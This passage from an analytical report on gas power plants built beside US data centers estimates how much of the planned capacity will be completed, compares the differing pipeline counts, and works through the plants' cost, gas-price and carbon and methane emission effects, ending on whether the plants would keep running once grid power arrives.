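In the example above, the cloud company would stop making a profit if its prices fell by about 15%. With grid power, it could survive a fall of 27%. A company that orders a gas plant therefore depends more on high prices, although most of its risk comes from the computers, which it would have to buy even if it used grid power.

An AI developer earning around $100 billion per gigawatt could absorb the four-year premium much more easily. If its revenue fell by 90%, the premium would still be only about 13% of what remained. Such a fall would probably hurt the developer in other ways, since it would have signed long contracts for computers at the old prices.

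A data center can charge little for each AI task and still earn high revenue if it handles enough of them. The IEA finds that the energy used per task has fallen at least tenfold each year, so a gigawatt can handle many more tasks than before. The major AI companies also reported that their revenue grew about fivefold over the past year. If the price per task falls no faster than the energy used per task, a gigawatt can earn as much as before.

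If prices fall steadily, the first years of a data center's life are its most profitable, which strengthens the case for opening early. A sudden crash would weaken that case, especially if it came after the developer had paid for the plant but before the site opened.

A crash would also reduce the plant's resale value, because failed projects would all put their turbines and engines on the market as buyers disappeared. Companies such as VoltaGrid own the generators and sell power under long contracts, so a large technology company could still have to pay for electricity it no longer wanted. If a smaller tenant went bankrupt, the power company and its lenders would lose money instead.

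### Who else pays

Amazon's promise that its Pecos County plant will not raise families' bills is most plausible if the region has little spare capacity. According to the IEA, new demand can raise prices in such a region because it requires new plants and lines. A data center that never uses the grid avoids this. In a region with plenty of spare capacity, households could lose out from an off-grid data center, since a large, steady customer would have helped pay for the existing grid.

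The claim is weaker for sites that keep a grid connection. A data center with a 1 GW plant and a 1 GW connection may rarely use the grid, but the grid still needs enough capacity to supply it. Other customers avoid the cost of that capacity only if the data center pays for what it reserves, even when it doesn't use it.

It is even weaker if the data center takes over a plant that already serves the grid. Texas regulators have approved this arrangement for a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. The plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes when ERCOT asks. This protects other customers in an emergency but does not replace the supply they lose the rest of the time.

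Self-supply also doesn't stop the competition for turbines that worries Martos, and utilities usually pass higher turbine prices on to their customers. The effect on bills is hard to judge. About 20% of GE Vernova's gas equipment customers are data center operators, according to ServerNews, but some of the company's utility customers are also buying turbines to serve data centers. Developers who switch to piston engines ease the competition somewhat.

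Gas prices could affect more people, because households heat with gas and power stations burn it to supply the grid. If developers built all 165 GW planned in the US and ran the plants at 60% of capacity, they would burn about 20 billion cubic feet of gas a day, nearly a fifth of current US production. If developers built a fifth of that capacity, the plants would burn about 4 billion cubic feet a day.

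Holbrook and colleagues think the US has plenty of gas but has difficulty moving it. If they are right, a few large plants on a crowded pipeline could raise local prices even while gas stayed cheap nationally. New wells would limit a national price increase, but drillers and pipeline companies need time to respond.

Utilities would also burn gas to serve many of the same data centers, but a new combined-cycle plant would use up to a third less gas than piston engines to produce the same electricity. The machines that can be installed sooner therefore put more upward pressure on gas prices, and a family that heats with gas could pay more even if its electricity bill didn't change.

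## How much of the planned capacity is likely to be built

Developers will probably build 36 to 60 GW of the 181 GW of gas power planned at data centers, or between a fifth and a third. This estimate is rough because it relies on thin evidence about how often earlier US gas projects reached operation. By mid-2026, construction had begun on about 17 GW in the US, and more than half of the planned US capacity still had no named equipment supplier.

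### Three counts

Besides BloombergNEF, Global Energy Monitor and Cleanview publish widely cited counts.

| | BloombergNEF | Global Energy Monitor | Cleanview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 165 GW in the US, 181 GW worldwide | 189 GW in the US | 97 GW in the US |
| Date | November 2026 | Mid-2026 | August 2026 |
| Sources | Permits, news reports, company announcements | Regulatory filings, air permits, company announcements | Permits and equipment deals |
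| Plants included | Beside a data center | Behind the meter or dedicated to data centers | Behind the meter |
| Smallest plant | Not given | 50 MW (20 MW in the EU and UK) | Not given |
| Phased projects | Probably at full size | At full size | At full size |

The three organizations use many of the same public records, so their totals do not independently confirm one another. The totals differ partly because the organizations count different kinds of plants. According to Martos (2026), Global Energy Monitor includes any plant built mainly to serve data centers, whether it is behind the meter or "dedicated" to them. A dedicated plant could presumably deliver its power over a utility's lines, in which case a count of behind-the-meter plants would leave it out.

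Cleanview is probably the strictest of the three. For its first survey, it looked for equipment deals and permits instead of relying on press releases, and found specific deals at about two-thirds of the 46 projects. That survey's total of 56 GW appears to measure the data centers' load. *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom*, an AFP report in The Star, describes Cleanview's newer figure of 97 GW as generating capacity. On-site plants are usually larger than the load they serve, so part of the increase may come from the change in what Cleanview measured.

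Texas accounts for much of the gap between the highest and lowest totals. Global Energy Monitor counts 77 GW of data center plants there, while Cleanview counts a little over 40 GW. The minimum size for including a plant matters far less, since a hundred plants of 49 MW would add only 4.9 GW. Global Energy Monitor's minimum also varies by location, so the 49.9 MW plant proposed in Cardiff is large enough for its list but would be too small in Texas.

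The 97 GW figure can also cause confusion, because IBTimes UK's *A Close Look Behind the Boom in Gas-Fired Power Projects* gives just over 97 GW as Global Energy Monitor's own total for 2025, before that total nearly doubled.

### Tracing the plant in Pecos County

Analysts often have to work out who is behind a plant. Cleanview's founder describes how the company linked one of the largest to Amazon (Thomas (2026), in *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants*):

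1. In August 2025 Pacifico Energy, the original developer, applied for an air permit for a gas plant in Pecos County, Texas, called GW Ranch. A notice from the state regulator, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), gives the location as an undeveloped site about 17 miles north of Fort Stockton.
2. In January 2026 TCEQ issued the permit, which covers 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 7.65 GW. No tenant was publicly known.
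3. In early August Amazon filed three construction permits for data center buildings, with work to begin immediately.
4. Cleanview checked satellite images. One from July 24 showed that crews had started clearing land at the site described in the air permit records.
5. Cleanview contacted Amazon, which confirmed that it had acquired the site and planned to buy the plant's power.

A count based on permits could therefore have included GW Ranch at least six months before the public knew who would use its electricity. It could also have included far more capacity than the developer, Pacifico Energy, expected to build soon. The company planned an initial phase of 1 GW that would start producing power in the first half of 2027.

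All three organizations nevertheless appear to count the whole plant. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) lists it at 7.65 GW in Global Energy Monitor's pipeline, and AFP reports that Cleanview added it at 7.5 GW. Day and Chediak, who used BloombergNEF's data, say that Amazon's and Microsoft's plants in West Texas could together generate more than 10 GW, a total that requires Amazon's plant at full size.

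Even the finished plant would deliver much less than 7.65 GW. Thomas explains in a clarification to the article that 7.65 GW is the combined maximum of the 35 turbines, while the permit describes a nominal output of 5 GW. The plant would have 53% more capacity than it delivers, which is within the 30 to 70% range that the IEA gives for off-grid sites.

Nothing in these records shows that Amazon has the turbines. Each would have a capacity of about 219 MW, and turbines that large have the longest delivery times. Amazon's money and its confirmation make the project far more credible than it was in January, but the cleared land is better evidence that the data center will open than that all 35 turbines will run.

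### How far along the plants are

| Stage | Capacity | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US plants not yet operating | 189 GW | Mid-2026 | Martos |
| Under construction in the US | 16.9 GW | Mid-2026 | Martos |
| Operating in the US | 2 GW | August 2026 | The Star |
| Operating in the US | 4.9 GW | Autumn 2026 | Newsroom America |

Both figures for operating plants come from Cleanview. Developers may have switched on almost 3 GW within a few months, but Cleanview may also have changed what it counts.

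None of the three organizations includes a total for permitted plants in its headline figures. Such a total would be useful, although GW Ranch shows that a developer can get a permit before it has a publicly known customer. Global Energy Monitor lists 172 GW of the 189 GW as "announced" or "pre-construction," its two categories for plants that are not yet under construction.

Plants for data centers are at an earlier stage than other gas plants. The US pipeline of gas plants totals 378 GW, of which developers are building 52 GW. Without the data center plants, the pipeline is 189 GW, and developers are building 35 GW, or 19%, of it, compared with 9% for the data center plants. Much of the difference is probably due to age, since many of the data center projects entered the count only this year.

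Whether a project has a target date is another sign of how serious the plan is. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) could match only 56% of the 124 GW the company was tracking in July to a planned opening date. It describes 50 GW as speculative projects with no timeline. Global Energy Monitor has no start year for nearly a quarter of its data center plants.

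In the first half of 2026, developers postponed the start year of roughly 45 GW of gas capacity that they had not begun to build, according to Martos. That figure may include plants with no connection to data centers.

### The 30% rule

Thomas told Axios that about 30% of proposed gas projects in the US have historically reached commercial operation. At that rate, about 54 GW of BloombergNEF's 181 GW would be built, including about 50 GW in the US.

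The evidence behind the rate is limited. Axios attributes it to Thomas without giving the years or projects it covers, and it is unclear whether he means 30% of projects or of capacity. The distinction matters because a few very large sites make up much of the capacity on the data center list. If he means projects, and large ones fail more often than small ones, developers will build less than 30% of the capacity.

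Thomas checks the result against past construction. If developers built 30% of the 378 GW over ten years, they would add about 11 GW a year, slightly more than the average from 2005 to 2024. The US industry has built at that pace before, so the 30% rate is plausible, but the check does not show that the rate applies to data centers.

Thomas himself expects less. He estimates that developers will complete 20 to 25% of the US pipeline, because many of the plants depend on uncertain data center projects. If the half of the pipeline with no link to data centers still finishes at the historical 30%, his estimate implies a rate of only 10 to 20% for the data center half:

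| Completion rate | Built worldwide, of 181 GW | Built in the US, of 165 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 GW | 17 GW |
| 20% | 36 GW | 33 GW |
| 25% | 45 GW | 41 GW |
| 30% | 54 GW | 50 GW |

The 10% row is almost certainly too low. Its US total of 17 GW is about what developers were already building in mid-2026, so nearly every other project would have to fail for it to be right. If developers finish everything under construction, they would need to complete only one in nine of the remaining gigawatts to reach 33 GW, and a little over one in five to reach 50 GW.

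BloombergNEF's data on opening dates suggest a similar range. If developers completed half of the capacity that had an opening date as of July and none of the rest, they would build 28% of the total.

A 30% completion rate would give 57 GW from Global Energy Monitor's 189 GW, but 29 GW from Cleanview's 97 GW. The rate should be higher for Cleanview's list than for one that includes more early announcements, because Cleanview has already checked for permits and equipment deals.

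### Why developers could build more

Many of the buyers are richer than the companies that usually build power plants. Amazon and Microsoft can pay for a gas plant without having to persuade a bank to finance it. Heatmap News' *How to Understand America's Gigantic Natural Gas Buildout* (2026) cites Amazon's plant and a 9.2 GW project by OpenAI and Nvidia, which became public within about a week of each other in August, as signs of a new kind of gas boom. Thomas reports that in August Amazon was also negotiating with the companies behind the 4.5 GW Homer City gas plant project in Pennsylvania.

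Projects with signed tenants are also more likely to be built, because their developers can borrow against the future rent. A developer without a tenant has to find a lender willing to lend on expected demand. AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed leases for more than 10 GW of behind-the-meter power, according to The Star. Thomas says a growing share of projects have begun construction or signed important tenants in recent months.

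Many proposals for ordinary power plants fail while waiting for the grid connection they need to sell their electricity. An off-grid plant at a data center does not need one, so the historical completion rate may be too low for it.

Equipment orders are also rising. S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026) puts turbine orders at 51 GW in 2025, though utilities placed some of them. Global Energy Monitor's count also shows the switch to piston engines, with engine capacity planned for data centers more than tripling in six months to 45 GW.

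Building 50 GW over nine years means adding less than 6 GW a year. INNIO alone plans to make around 10 GW of engines a year by 2030, though not all of them will go to American data centers. Equipment shortages will therefore probably delay plants more than they reduce the number open by 2035.

### Why developers could build less

Some of the proposals are duplicates, as in the grid queues. Two developers competing for the same tenant can also each plan gas plants. The historical rate already reflects ordinary duplicates, but the AI boom has probably made them more common.

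Many of the data centers also have inexperienced developers. BloombergNEF found that companies that had never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects, totaling 87 GW. Experienced developers are planning much larger projects than they have built before. Among the 100 largest projects, the median one announced in late 2025 was 8.7 times the size of its developer's largest completed project. BloombergNEF says this makes the projects harder to carry out, though it may not lead to cancellations.

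The four largest cloud companies take an average of 5.3 years to plan and build a data center, while other developers take 8.4 years. A project that one of these other developers announced in 2026 could easily open after 2034, and its gas plant would have no load to serve until then.

Running an off-grid site is hard even for a company that can afford the equipment. In July, Latitude Media reported that only one fully off-grid data center was operating in the US, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Tim Hade of the energy company Voltus told the outlet that too few workers have the electrical skills to build such systems. BloombergNEF also found that two data centers with on-site gas, Stargate Abilene in Texas and xAI's Colossus 1, had performance problems after they began operating.

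Demand after 2030 is also uncertain. Gregory Gangelhoff of the consulting firm E3 told S&P Global that more power is clearly better for the next three years, but that companies may hesitate over projects that would open five or six years from now. Such doubts are most likely to affect large combined-cycle plants because they take the longest to build.

### The Texas pause and other moratoriums

Texas has about two-fifths of Global Energy Monitor's planned data center capacity, so a long ban there could reduce the national total considerably. Governor Greg Abbott's pause had two parts:

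- On August 3, 2026, he ordered ERCOT to stop connecting new data centers to the grid while it audited them. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that the order could delay about 300 large data centers, though many others fell outside it.
- On September 21 he told TCEQ to stop issuing permits for data center projects until ERCOT and the state's water planning board had finished their audits (Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*).

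The August order strengthened the case for on-site gas by making the grid less attractive to developers. The September order weakened that case because it affected the gas plants, which need air permits from TCEQ.

TCEQ seems to have applied the September order unevenly. Two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker, found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order, including at least six new stormwater permits, which developers need before clearing and excavating large sites (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). TCEQ said it was complying with the order and had suspended those six permits (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*).

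TCEQ was reviewing data center permits again by November 18, according to Rains (2026) in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. KXXV's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) describes this as the end of the pause on permit approvals. The pause lasted about eight weeks, which is a short delay for plants that take years to build. GW Ranch already had its air permit.

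ERCOT's audit could have a larger effect if it exposes projects without a tenant or financing. Rains calls Abbott the outgoing governor, so his successor will decide much of the response to the findings.

Other places have imposed moratoriums. In July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, enacted the first statewide one, which gives regulators up to a year to write rules. Latitude Media reported that 15 state legislatures had considered temporary bans, though nearly half of the proposals had failed. In September the board of Loudoun County, in Northern Virginia, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline alongside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

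Developers can respond to a local ban by moving their projects, so moratoriums will probably reduce the national total by less than the capacity they block. They could have a larger effect if they spread to the states with the most planned gas, or if developers could no longer count on getting a permit anywhere.

### Would the plants close the gap?

BloombergNEF estimated in July that US developers would have to build 48 GW of on-site gas by 2035 for its main forecast of data center growth to come true. It assumed that the grid would connect 10 GW of new data centers a year, the most connected in any year so far. Over ten years, that would cover about 100 GW of the 147 GW of expected growth.

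Under the 30% rule, about 50 GW of the 165 GW now planned in the US would be built, slightly more than BloombergNEF's 48 GW. But the 48 GW is almost the same as the demand left over, so it seems to allow little or nothing for spare machines. If the plants need 30 to 70% extra capacity, 50 GW of them could serve only 29 to 38 GW of demand. That would leave a gap of 10 to 19 GW, although sites that also have a grid connection would need fewer spares.

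In Krawczyk's gloomier account of BloombergNEF's finding, data centers would still be 19 GW short in 2035 even if many developers installed their own turbines. Her article puts the record for grid connections at 7 GW a year instead of 10. That difference adds up to 30 GW over ten years, so modestly faster grid connections could matter as much as a large share of the gas plants.

BloombergNEF also modeled that the US would add 207 GW of data center capacity by 2033 if AI chip sales were the only limit, 63 GW more than in its main forecast. The firm does not think the credible on-site gas projects announced so far would be enough to power that capacity unless the grid could connect data centers much faster. The 50 GW of projects without a timeline would help, but developers seem least likely to finish those.

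## Carbon emissions if the plants run

BloombergNEF estimates that the gas plants planned at US data centers would emit about 345 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year if developers built them all. That is nearly a quarter of the US power industry's 2025 emissions. Developers will probably finish only a fifth to a third of the capacity, which would emit roughly 70 to 140 million tonnes a year. The increase in total US emissions could be smaller, because the grid would also have emitted carbon dioxide to supply the same data centers.

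### How the calculation works

A plant's yearly emissions are its capacity, times the 8,760 hours in a year, times its capacity factor, times its emissions intensity. Emissions intensity is the carbon dioxide a plant emits per unit of electricity, in tonnes per megawatt-hour. Day and Chediak published an estimate in August 2026 that works as an example:

1. Developers had planned 126 GW of on-site gas in the US. Running at full power all year, the plants would generate 1,104 TWh (126 × 8.76).
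2. At a capacity factor of 60%, they would generate 662 TWh.
3. Day and Chediak's total is 318 million tonnes, which implies an intensity of 0.48 tonnes per megawatt-hour (318 ÷ 662).
4. The US power industry emitted about 1,485 million tonnes in 2025, so the plants would add the equivalent of 21%.

If they ran at full power all year, the same plants would emit 530 million tonnes, a little over a third of the industry's total. This is an upper limit, because a plant with spare machines cannot run all of them at once unless it has another customer for the electricity.

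The intensity depends on which machines developers install. Day and Chediak assumed a typical simple-cycle generator, now one of the most common types on the list, but 0.48 is low for one. The Environmental Integrity Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter enforcement of pollution laws, uses a separate figure for each type. Its figures come from *The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026). The table below converts them to metric tonnes and applies them to the 662 TWh.

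| Machine | Tonnes per megawatt-hour | Yearly emissions from 662 TWh | Share of 2025 US power emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle turbine | 0.60 | 396 million tonnes | 27% |
| Piston engine | 0.44 | 294 million tonnes | 20% |
| Combined-cycle plant | 0.39 | 258 million tonnes | 17% |

Day and Chediak's total therefore fits a mix of simple-cycle turbines and engines better than turbines alone. Each change of ten percentage points in the capacity factor changes the total by 53 million tonnes, so running the plants at 40% instead of 60% would cut emissions slightly more than replacing every simple-cycle turbine with a piston engine.

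### Why the published totals differ

Bird and colleagues counted 74 planned plants with a total capacity of 143 GW, and found that the plants could emit 662 million short tons of greenhouse gases a year. That is about 600 million metric tonnes, or 40% of the power industry's emissions in 2025.

Their total is almost twice Day and Chediak's, mainly because they assume each plant runs as much as it is able or allowed to. If 143 GW of plants ran at full capacity all year, 600 million tonnes would equal 0.48 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the same intensity as in the August estimate. At 60% of capacity, the plants would emit about 360 million tonnes.

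Bird and colleagues used the emissions in the permit documents for plants that had applied for an air permit. For the 43 projects that had not applied by the end of April 2026, they assumed year-round operation and simple-cycle turbines unless the developer had announced something else.

That assumption greatly affects some of the report's most striking examples. The biggest emitter on the list is the Portsmouth Powered Land Project, a 9.2 GW plant in Ohio. Bird and colleagues estimate it could emit 53 million short tons a year, more than the 48 million New York City emitted in 2024. If the developer built a combined-cycle plant instead, the estimate would be about 35 million, below New York's total.

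Permits are better evidence than press releases, but they limit emissions rather than predict them. The limit for Amazon's 7.65 GW plant in Pecos County is 33.2 million short tons (30.1 million metric tonnes) a year. If the plant delivered only its nominal 5 GW all year at the intensity the permit implies, it would emit about 20 million tonnes. A few permits are much tighter. The limit for NRG's planned 2 GW plant in Hood County, Texas, is too low for the plant to run at full power all year, even with combined-cycle units.

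AFP reported that the 97 GW of on-site plants in Cleanview's count would "easily top" 200 million tons of carbon dioxide a year even under very conservative assumptions, but did not give the assumptions. If all 97 GW were combined-cycle plants running at 60% of capacity, they would emit almost exactly 200 million tonnes a year. Many developers are buying less efficient machines, so the description "very conservative" seems fair for this count.

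Global Energy Monitor's 189 GW figure measures capacity, so calculating total emissions requires assumptions from elsewhere. The table below uses the August estimate's assumptions.

| Source of the estimate | US capacity | Capacity factor | Yearly emissions, metric | Share of 2025 US power emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFP, from Cleanview's count | 97 GW | Not given | Over 200 million tonnes | Over 13% |
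| Day and Chediak | 126 GW | 60% | 318 million tonnes | 21% |
| BloombergNEF | 165 GW | Not given | 345 million tonnes | 23% |
| Calculated from Global Energy Monitor's count | 189 GW | 60% | 477 million tonnes | 32% |
| Day and Chediak, upper case | 126 GW | 100% | 530 million tonnes | 36% |
| Bird and colleagues | 143 GW | Up to 100% | 600 million tonnes | 40% |

BloombergNEF assumes lower emissions per gigawatt than Day and Chediak, who used BloombergNEF's data. Their method would give 416 million tonnes for 165 GW. BloombergNEF must therefore expect the plants to run less, burn less gas per unit of electricity, or both. Either a capacity factor of about 50% or an emissions intensity of 0.40 at a capacity factor of 60% would explain the whole difference.

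### BloombergNEF's 10%

The BloombergNEF study also estimates that the US plants would raise emissions by "an amount equivalent to 10% of US power sector emissions in 2025." Ten percent of 1,485 million tonnes is about 149 million, less than half of the 345 million the study gives for the plants' own emissions. Both figures assume that developers build every announced US plant, and the study's executive summary does not explain the difference.

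The most likely explanation is that 345 million tonnes is a gross figure, covering everything the plants emit, and the 10% is a net one. The net figure would leave out emissions that would have happened without the plants, for instance from power stations supplying the same data centers through the grid. BloombergNEF does not confirm this in the summary, but the sentence about the 10% comes straight after one comparing on-site gas with grid electricity, which supports this reading.

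If the reading is right, BloombergNEF expects the grid would emit about 196 million tonnes to supply the same electricity (345 − 149). The plants would generate between 720 and 870 TWh under the two sets of assumptions above, so the grid would emit between 0.23 and 0.27 tonnes per megawatt-hour, well below the recent US average of about 0.37. BloombergNEF may have used a forecast of a cleaner grid, which would make sense for plants that have yet to open. With today's average, the net increase would be only 2 to 5%.

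### What the plants would replace

The net figure depends on what the data centers would do without their own plants. The table uses the August estimate of 318 million tonnes from 662 TWh. A negative number means on-site gas would emit less than the alternative.

| Without the gas plants | Intensity of the alternative | Net emissions from on-site gas |
|---|---|---|
| The data centers do not run | 0 | 318 million tonnes |
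| New wind, solar or nuclear plants supply them | Close to 0 | About 318 million tonnes |
| The grid supplies them at the US average | 0.37 | 73 million tonnes |
| The grid supplies them at the Harvard study's average for large data centers | 0.56 | −53 million tonnes |
| Grid plants increase their output in 2030 | About 0.5–0.6 | −79 to −13 million tonnes |
| The grid adds plants and output by 2035 | About 0.15–0.4 | 53 to 219 million tonnes |

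The same plants could therefore add 318 million tonnes a year to emissions or slightly reduce them. The difference depends mostly on how carbon-intensive the power for existing data centers is and how the grid would respond to new ones.

### The Harvard study

The carbon intensity of grid power where data centers cluster can differ a good deal from the national average. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues studied 403 of the largest American sites. The team, led by researchers at Harvard's school of public health, estimated each site's electricity use for the year starting in May 2024, identified the power plants in its grid region, and assigned the site a share of those plants' emissions.

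The sites used 93.7 TWh and accounted for more than 52 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Their electricity averaged about 0.56 tonnes per megawatt-hour, 52% more than the US average of 0.369. If that figure is right, an average on-site gas plant would emit less carbon per megawatt-hour than the grid power large data centers use now. This conflicts with BloombergNEF's statement that on-site gas is more carbon-intensive than the grid in the markets where developers are building it.

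The researchers' other papers give similar results. A 2026 version of the study, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues), puts the intensity at 0.545, 48% above the average. The group's earlier *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) also found a 48% gap for a broader set of data centers. The papers share authors and much of their method, so they are not independent confirmations.

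All three figures may be too high. Guidi and colleagues find that fossil fuels supplied almost 60% of the large sites' electricity. For the overall intensity to reach 0.56 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the fossil-fuel plants would have to average about 0.93. Coal plants emit roughly 1 tonne per megawatt-hour and gas plants about half that or less, so nearly all the fossil power would have to come from coal, even though gas supplies far more American electricity than coal does.

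The fuel mix that Bird and colleagues cite for data centers in 2024 also suggests a lower number. Gas supplied about 40% of the electricity and coal 15%, and nuclear, wind and solar supplied nearly all the rest. That mix would emit between 0.31 and 0.39 tonnes per megawatt-hour, close to the national average. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 52% figure is weak evidence that on-site gas is cleaner than the grid.

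The national average is falling too. Guidi and colleagues' figures imply that the US used about 4,460 TWh of electricity in 2022. If use was similar in 2025, the industry's 1,485 million tonnes of emissions that year average 0.33 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Using that average would raise the net figure in the table from 73 million tonnes to almost 100 million.

### Average and marginal power

When a data center joins the grid, the extra electricity has to come from plants that can increase their output or from new ones, since existing wind farms and nuclear plants usually already produce what they can. Economists call this extra electricity marginal power. Its carbon intensity is a better guide to the emissions a new data center would add than the grid's average intensity, which covers everything the grid already generates.

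*The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (Carter, King and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, compares a middle forecast of data center growth with one in which demand grows 30% faster through 2030. In the model, the grid can add few new plants by then, so existing coal and gas plants run more and supply 55 to 85% of the extra electricity.

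Their results allow a rough estimate of marginal intensity:

1. Faster growth raises US power emissions in 2030 by about 110 to 130 million tonnes.
2. It raises data centers' share of generation from 10 to 14%. If the country generates between 4,500 and 5,000 TWh, that is about 210 to 230 TWh of extra demand.
3. The extra electricity therefore emits roughly 0.5 to 0.6 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

Grid electricity emits slightly more than on-site gas, probably because some of it comes from old coal plants, but in the 2030s it emits less. By 2035, faster data center growth adds 61 million tonnes of emissions in Rhodium's most favorable scenario for clean energy, where solar and wind farms supply most of the new capacity, and 148 million in the least favorable, where gas plants do. The faster growth raises data centers' share of generation from 12% to 18%, which suggests that each additional megawatt-hour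 emits between 0.15 and 0.4 tonnes.

BloombergNEF's implied 0.23 to 0.27 falls within the 2035 range, so its 10% is plausible as a net figure for that period but would be hard to defend for 2030.

Neither estimate fits the whole list of planned plants well. The 662 TWh in the August estimate is about three times the extra demand that Carter and colleagues modeled for 2030. Existing power stations could not supply that much just by running more, so many of the data centers would have to wait for new supply. During those years, the realistic alternative to on-site gas is often no data center at that site. In those cases, all of the plant's emissions are additional unless the computing moves elsewhere.

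A gas plant supplying a data center with a steady 1 GW would emit 4.2 million tonnes a year at 0.48 tonnes per megawatt-hour, or about 17 million tonnes over a four-year wait for a grid connection. If the plant were still running in 2035, it would add a net 0.7 to 2.9 million tonnes a year compared with grid power, depending on how clean the grid had become. The early years could matter more for the climate than BloombergNEF's emphasis on lock-in suggests, although if the plant ran for decades, the later additions could eventually exceed the emissions from the first four years.

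*Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (McClintock, Mohan et al., 2026), by another Rhodium team, compares on-site gas with a grid connection over a plant's life. It gives permanent off-grid gas a score of −9.0, on a scale where an ordinary US grid connection scores 0 and the maximum is 10. A gas plant that runs for seven years before the grid takes over scores −3.3. The shorter period explains most of the difference, since Rhodium assumes a 20-year life. The scores also reflect how much emissions change per dollar invested, so they can't be converted into tonnes. But they support the view that permanent gas is much worse than the grid once future changes to the grid are included.

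Technology companies' purchases of clean power could widen the gap further. Carter and colleagues note that corporate buyers in all industries contracted for about 130 GW of clean power between 2014 and 2025. A grid-connected data center that pays for new solar or nuclear capacity is a cleaner alternative to on-site gas than one that relies on the marginal grid, but only if nobody would have built that capacity otherwise.

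European data centers average 0.263 tonnes of emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity that reaches the computers, according to Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers*. That figure includes emissions from cooling and other overheads, so the grid power itself must be cleaner. On-site gas, at 0.48 tonnes, would emit at least 0.22 tonnes more per megawatt-hour than the average European grid, twice the difference in the US.

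### Methane leaks

Some gas leaks from wells, processing plants and pipelines before it is burned, and these leaks also warm the climate because gas is mostly methane. Bird and colleagues leave out leaks from any new gas infrastructure the plants would need, and the other totals appear to cover only emissions from the plants themselves.

Over 100 years, a tonne of methane causes about 30 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Over 20 years it causes about 80 times as much, because methane is a powerful greenhouse gas that mostly breaks down within a few decades. The effect of a 1% leak works out as follows:

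1. Burning a tonne of methane produces 2.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide.
2. If 1% of the gas leaks on the way, about 0.01 tonnes escapes for every tonne the plant burns.
3. That leak is equivalent to 0.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years, or 0.8 tonnes over 20 years.
4. It therefore adds about 11% to the plant's climate impact on the longer measure and 29% on the shorter one.

Official US figures put leaks at around 1% of gas production, while aircraft surveys have generally found more. The rate varies between gas fields, and some surveys have found several times as much in the Permian Basin, the oil and gas region where developers plan many of the West Texas plants. The table applies three possible leak rates to BloombergNEF's 345 million tonnes.

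| Share of gas that leaks | Total measured over 100 years | Total measured over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 383 million tonnes | 446 million tonnes |
| 2% | 422 million tonnes | 550 million tonnes |
| 3% | 461 million tonnes | 655 million tonnes |

Piston engines also release more unburned methane in their exhaust than turbines do. Switching from simple-cycle turbines to engines reduces gas use, but the extra methane could cancel part of the climate benefit.

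Methane leaks also widen the gap between the plants and the average US grid, because only part of the grid's electricity comes from gas. At a 2% leak rate, with methane's warming effect measured over 100 years, the plants in the August estimate would add about 120 million tonnes compared with the same electricity from the average grid, up from 73 million without leaks. The difference would be smaller if the grid met the new demand mostly with gas plants, which would have similar leaks.

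### Emissions at different completion rates

The next table covers the 165 GW planned in the US and leaves out methane leaks. The lower gross figures are scaled down from BloombergNEF's 345 million tonnes, and the higher ones use Day and Chediak's assumptions. The last column treats BloombergNEF's 10% as a net figure, which is an inference.

| Share built | Capacity | Gross emissions a year | Share of 2025 US power emissions | Net emissions a year |
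|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 GW | 35–42 million tonnes | 2–3% | 15 million tonnes |
| 20% | 33 GW | 69–83 million tonnes | 5–6% | 30 million tonnes |
| 30% | 50 GW | 104–125 million tonnes | 7–8% | 45 million tonnes |
| 50% | 83 GW | 173–208 million tonnes | 12–14% | 74 million tonnes |
| 100% | 165 GW | 345–416 million tonnes | 23–28% | 149 million tonnes |

The 30% row matches the historical completion rate for US gas projects. The gross figures for the rows with lower completion rates could be somewhat too small, because the plants that open first will include many of the less efficient machines. The 10% row is roughly what developers were already building in mid-2026, and even that would be a large increase over emissions from plants already operating. Bloomberg Law reported 2 GW operating worldwide in March, which emits about 5 million tonnes a year at the rate in the August estimate.

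## Whether the plants would keep running after the grid arrives

In much of the United States, a data center that already owned a gas plant could run it for less than the price of grid power. Many plants meant to supply power only until a grid connection arrives will therefore probably keep running for years afterward, as BloombergNEF fears. This is most likely for combined-cycle plants and at sites that keep adding computers. It is less likely where a developer rents its generators or must pay for its grid connection even if it doesn't use it. All of this is mostly untested, because very little on-site gas power is running yet.

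### The lock-in argument

Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Developers intend many of the plants as bridge power, to run only until the grid connection arrives.
2. By then the owner has paid for the plant and cannot get the money back by switching it off.
3. Fuel and maintenance cost less than the same electricity from the grid.
4. The owner therefore saves money by keeping the plant running.

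BloombergNEF gives the intention and the conclusion in its executive summary. The steps about cost are the usual economics behind such a conclusion.

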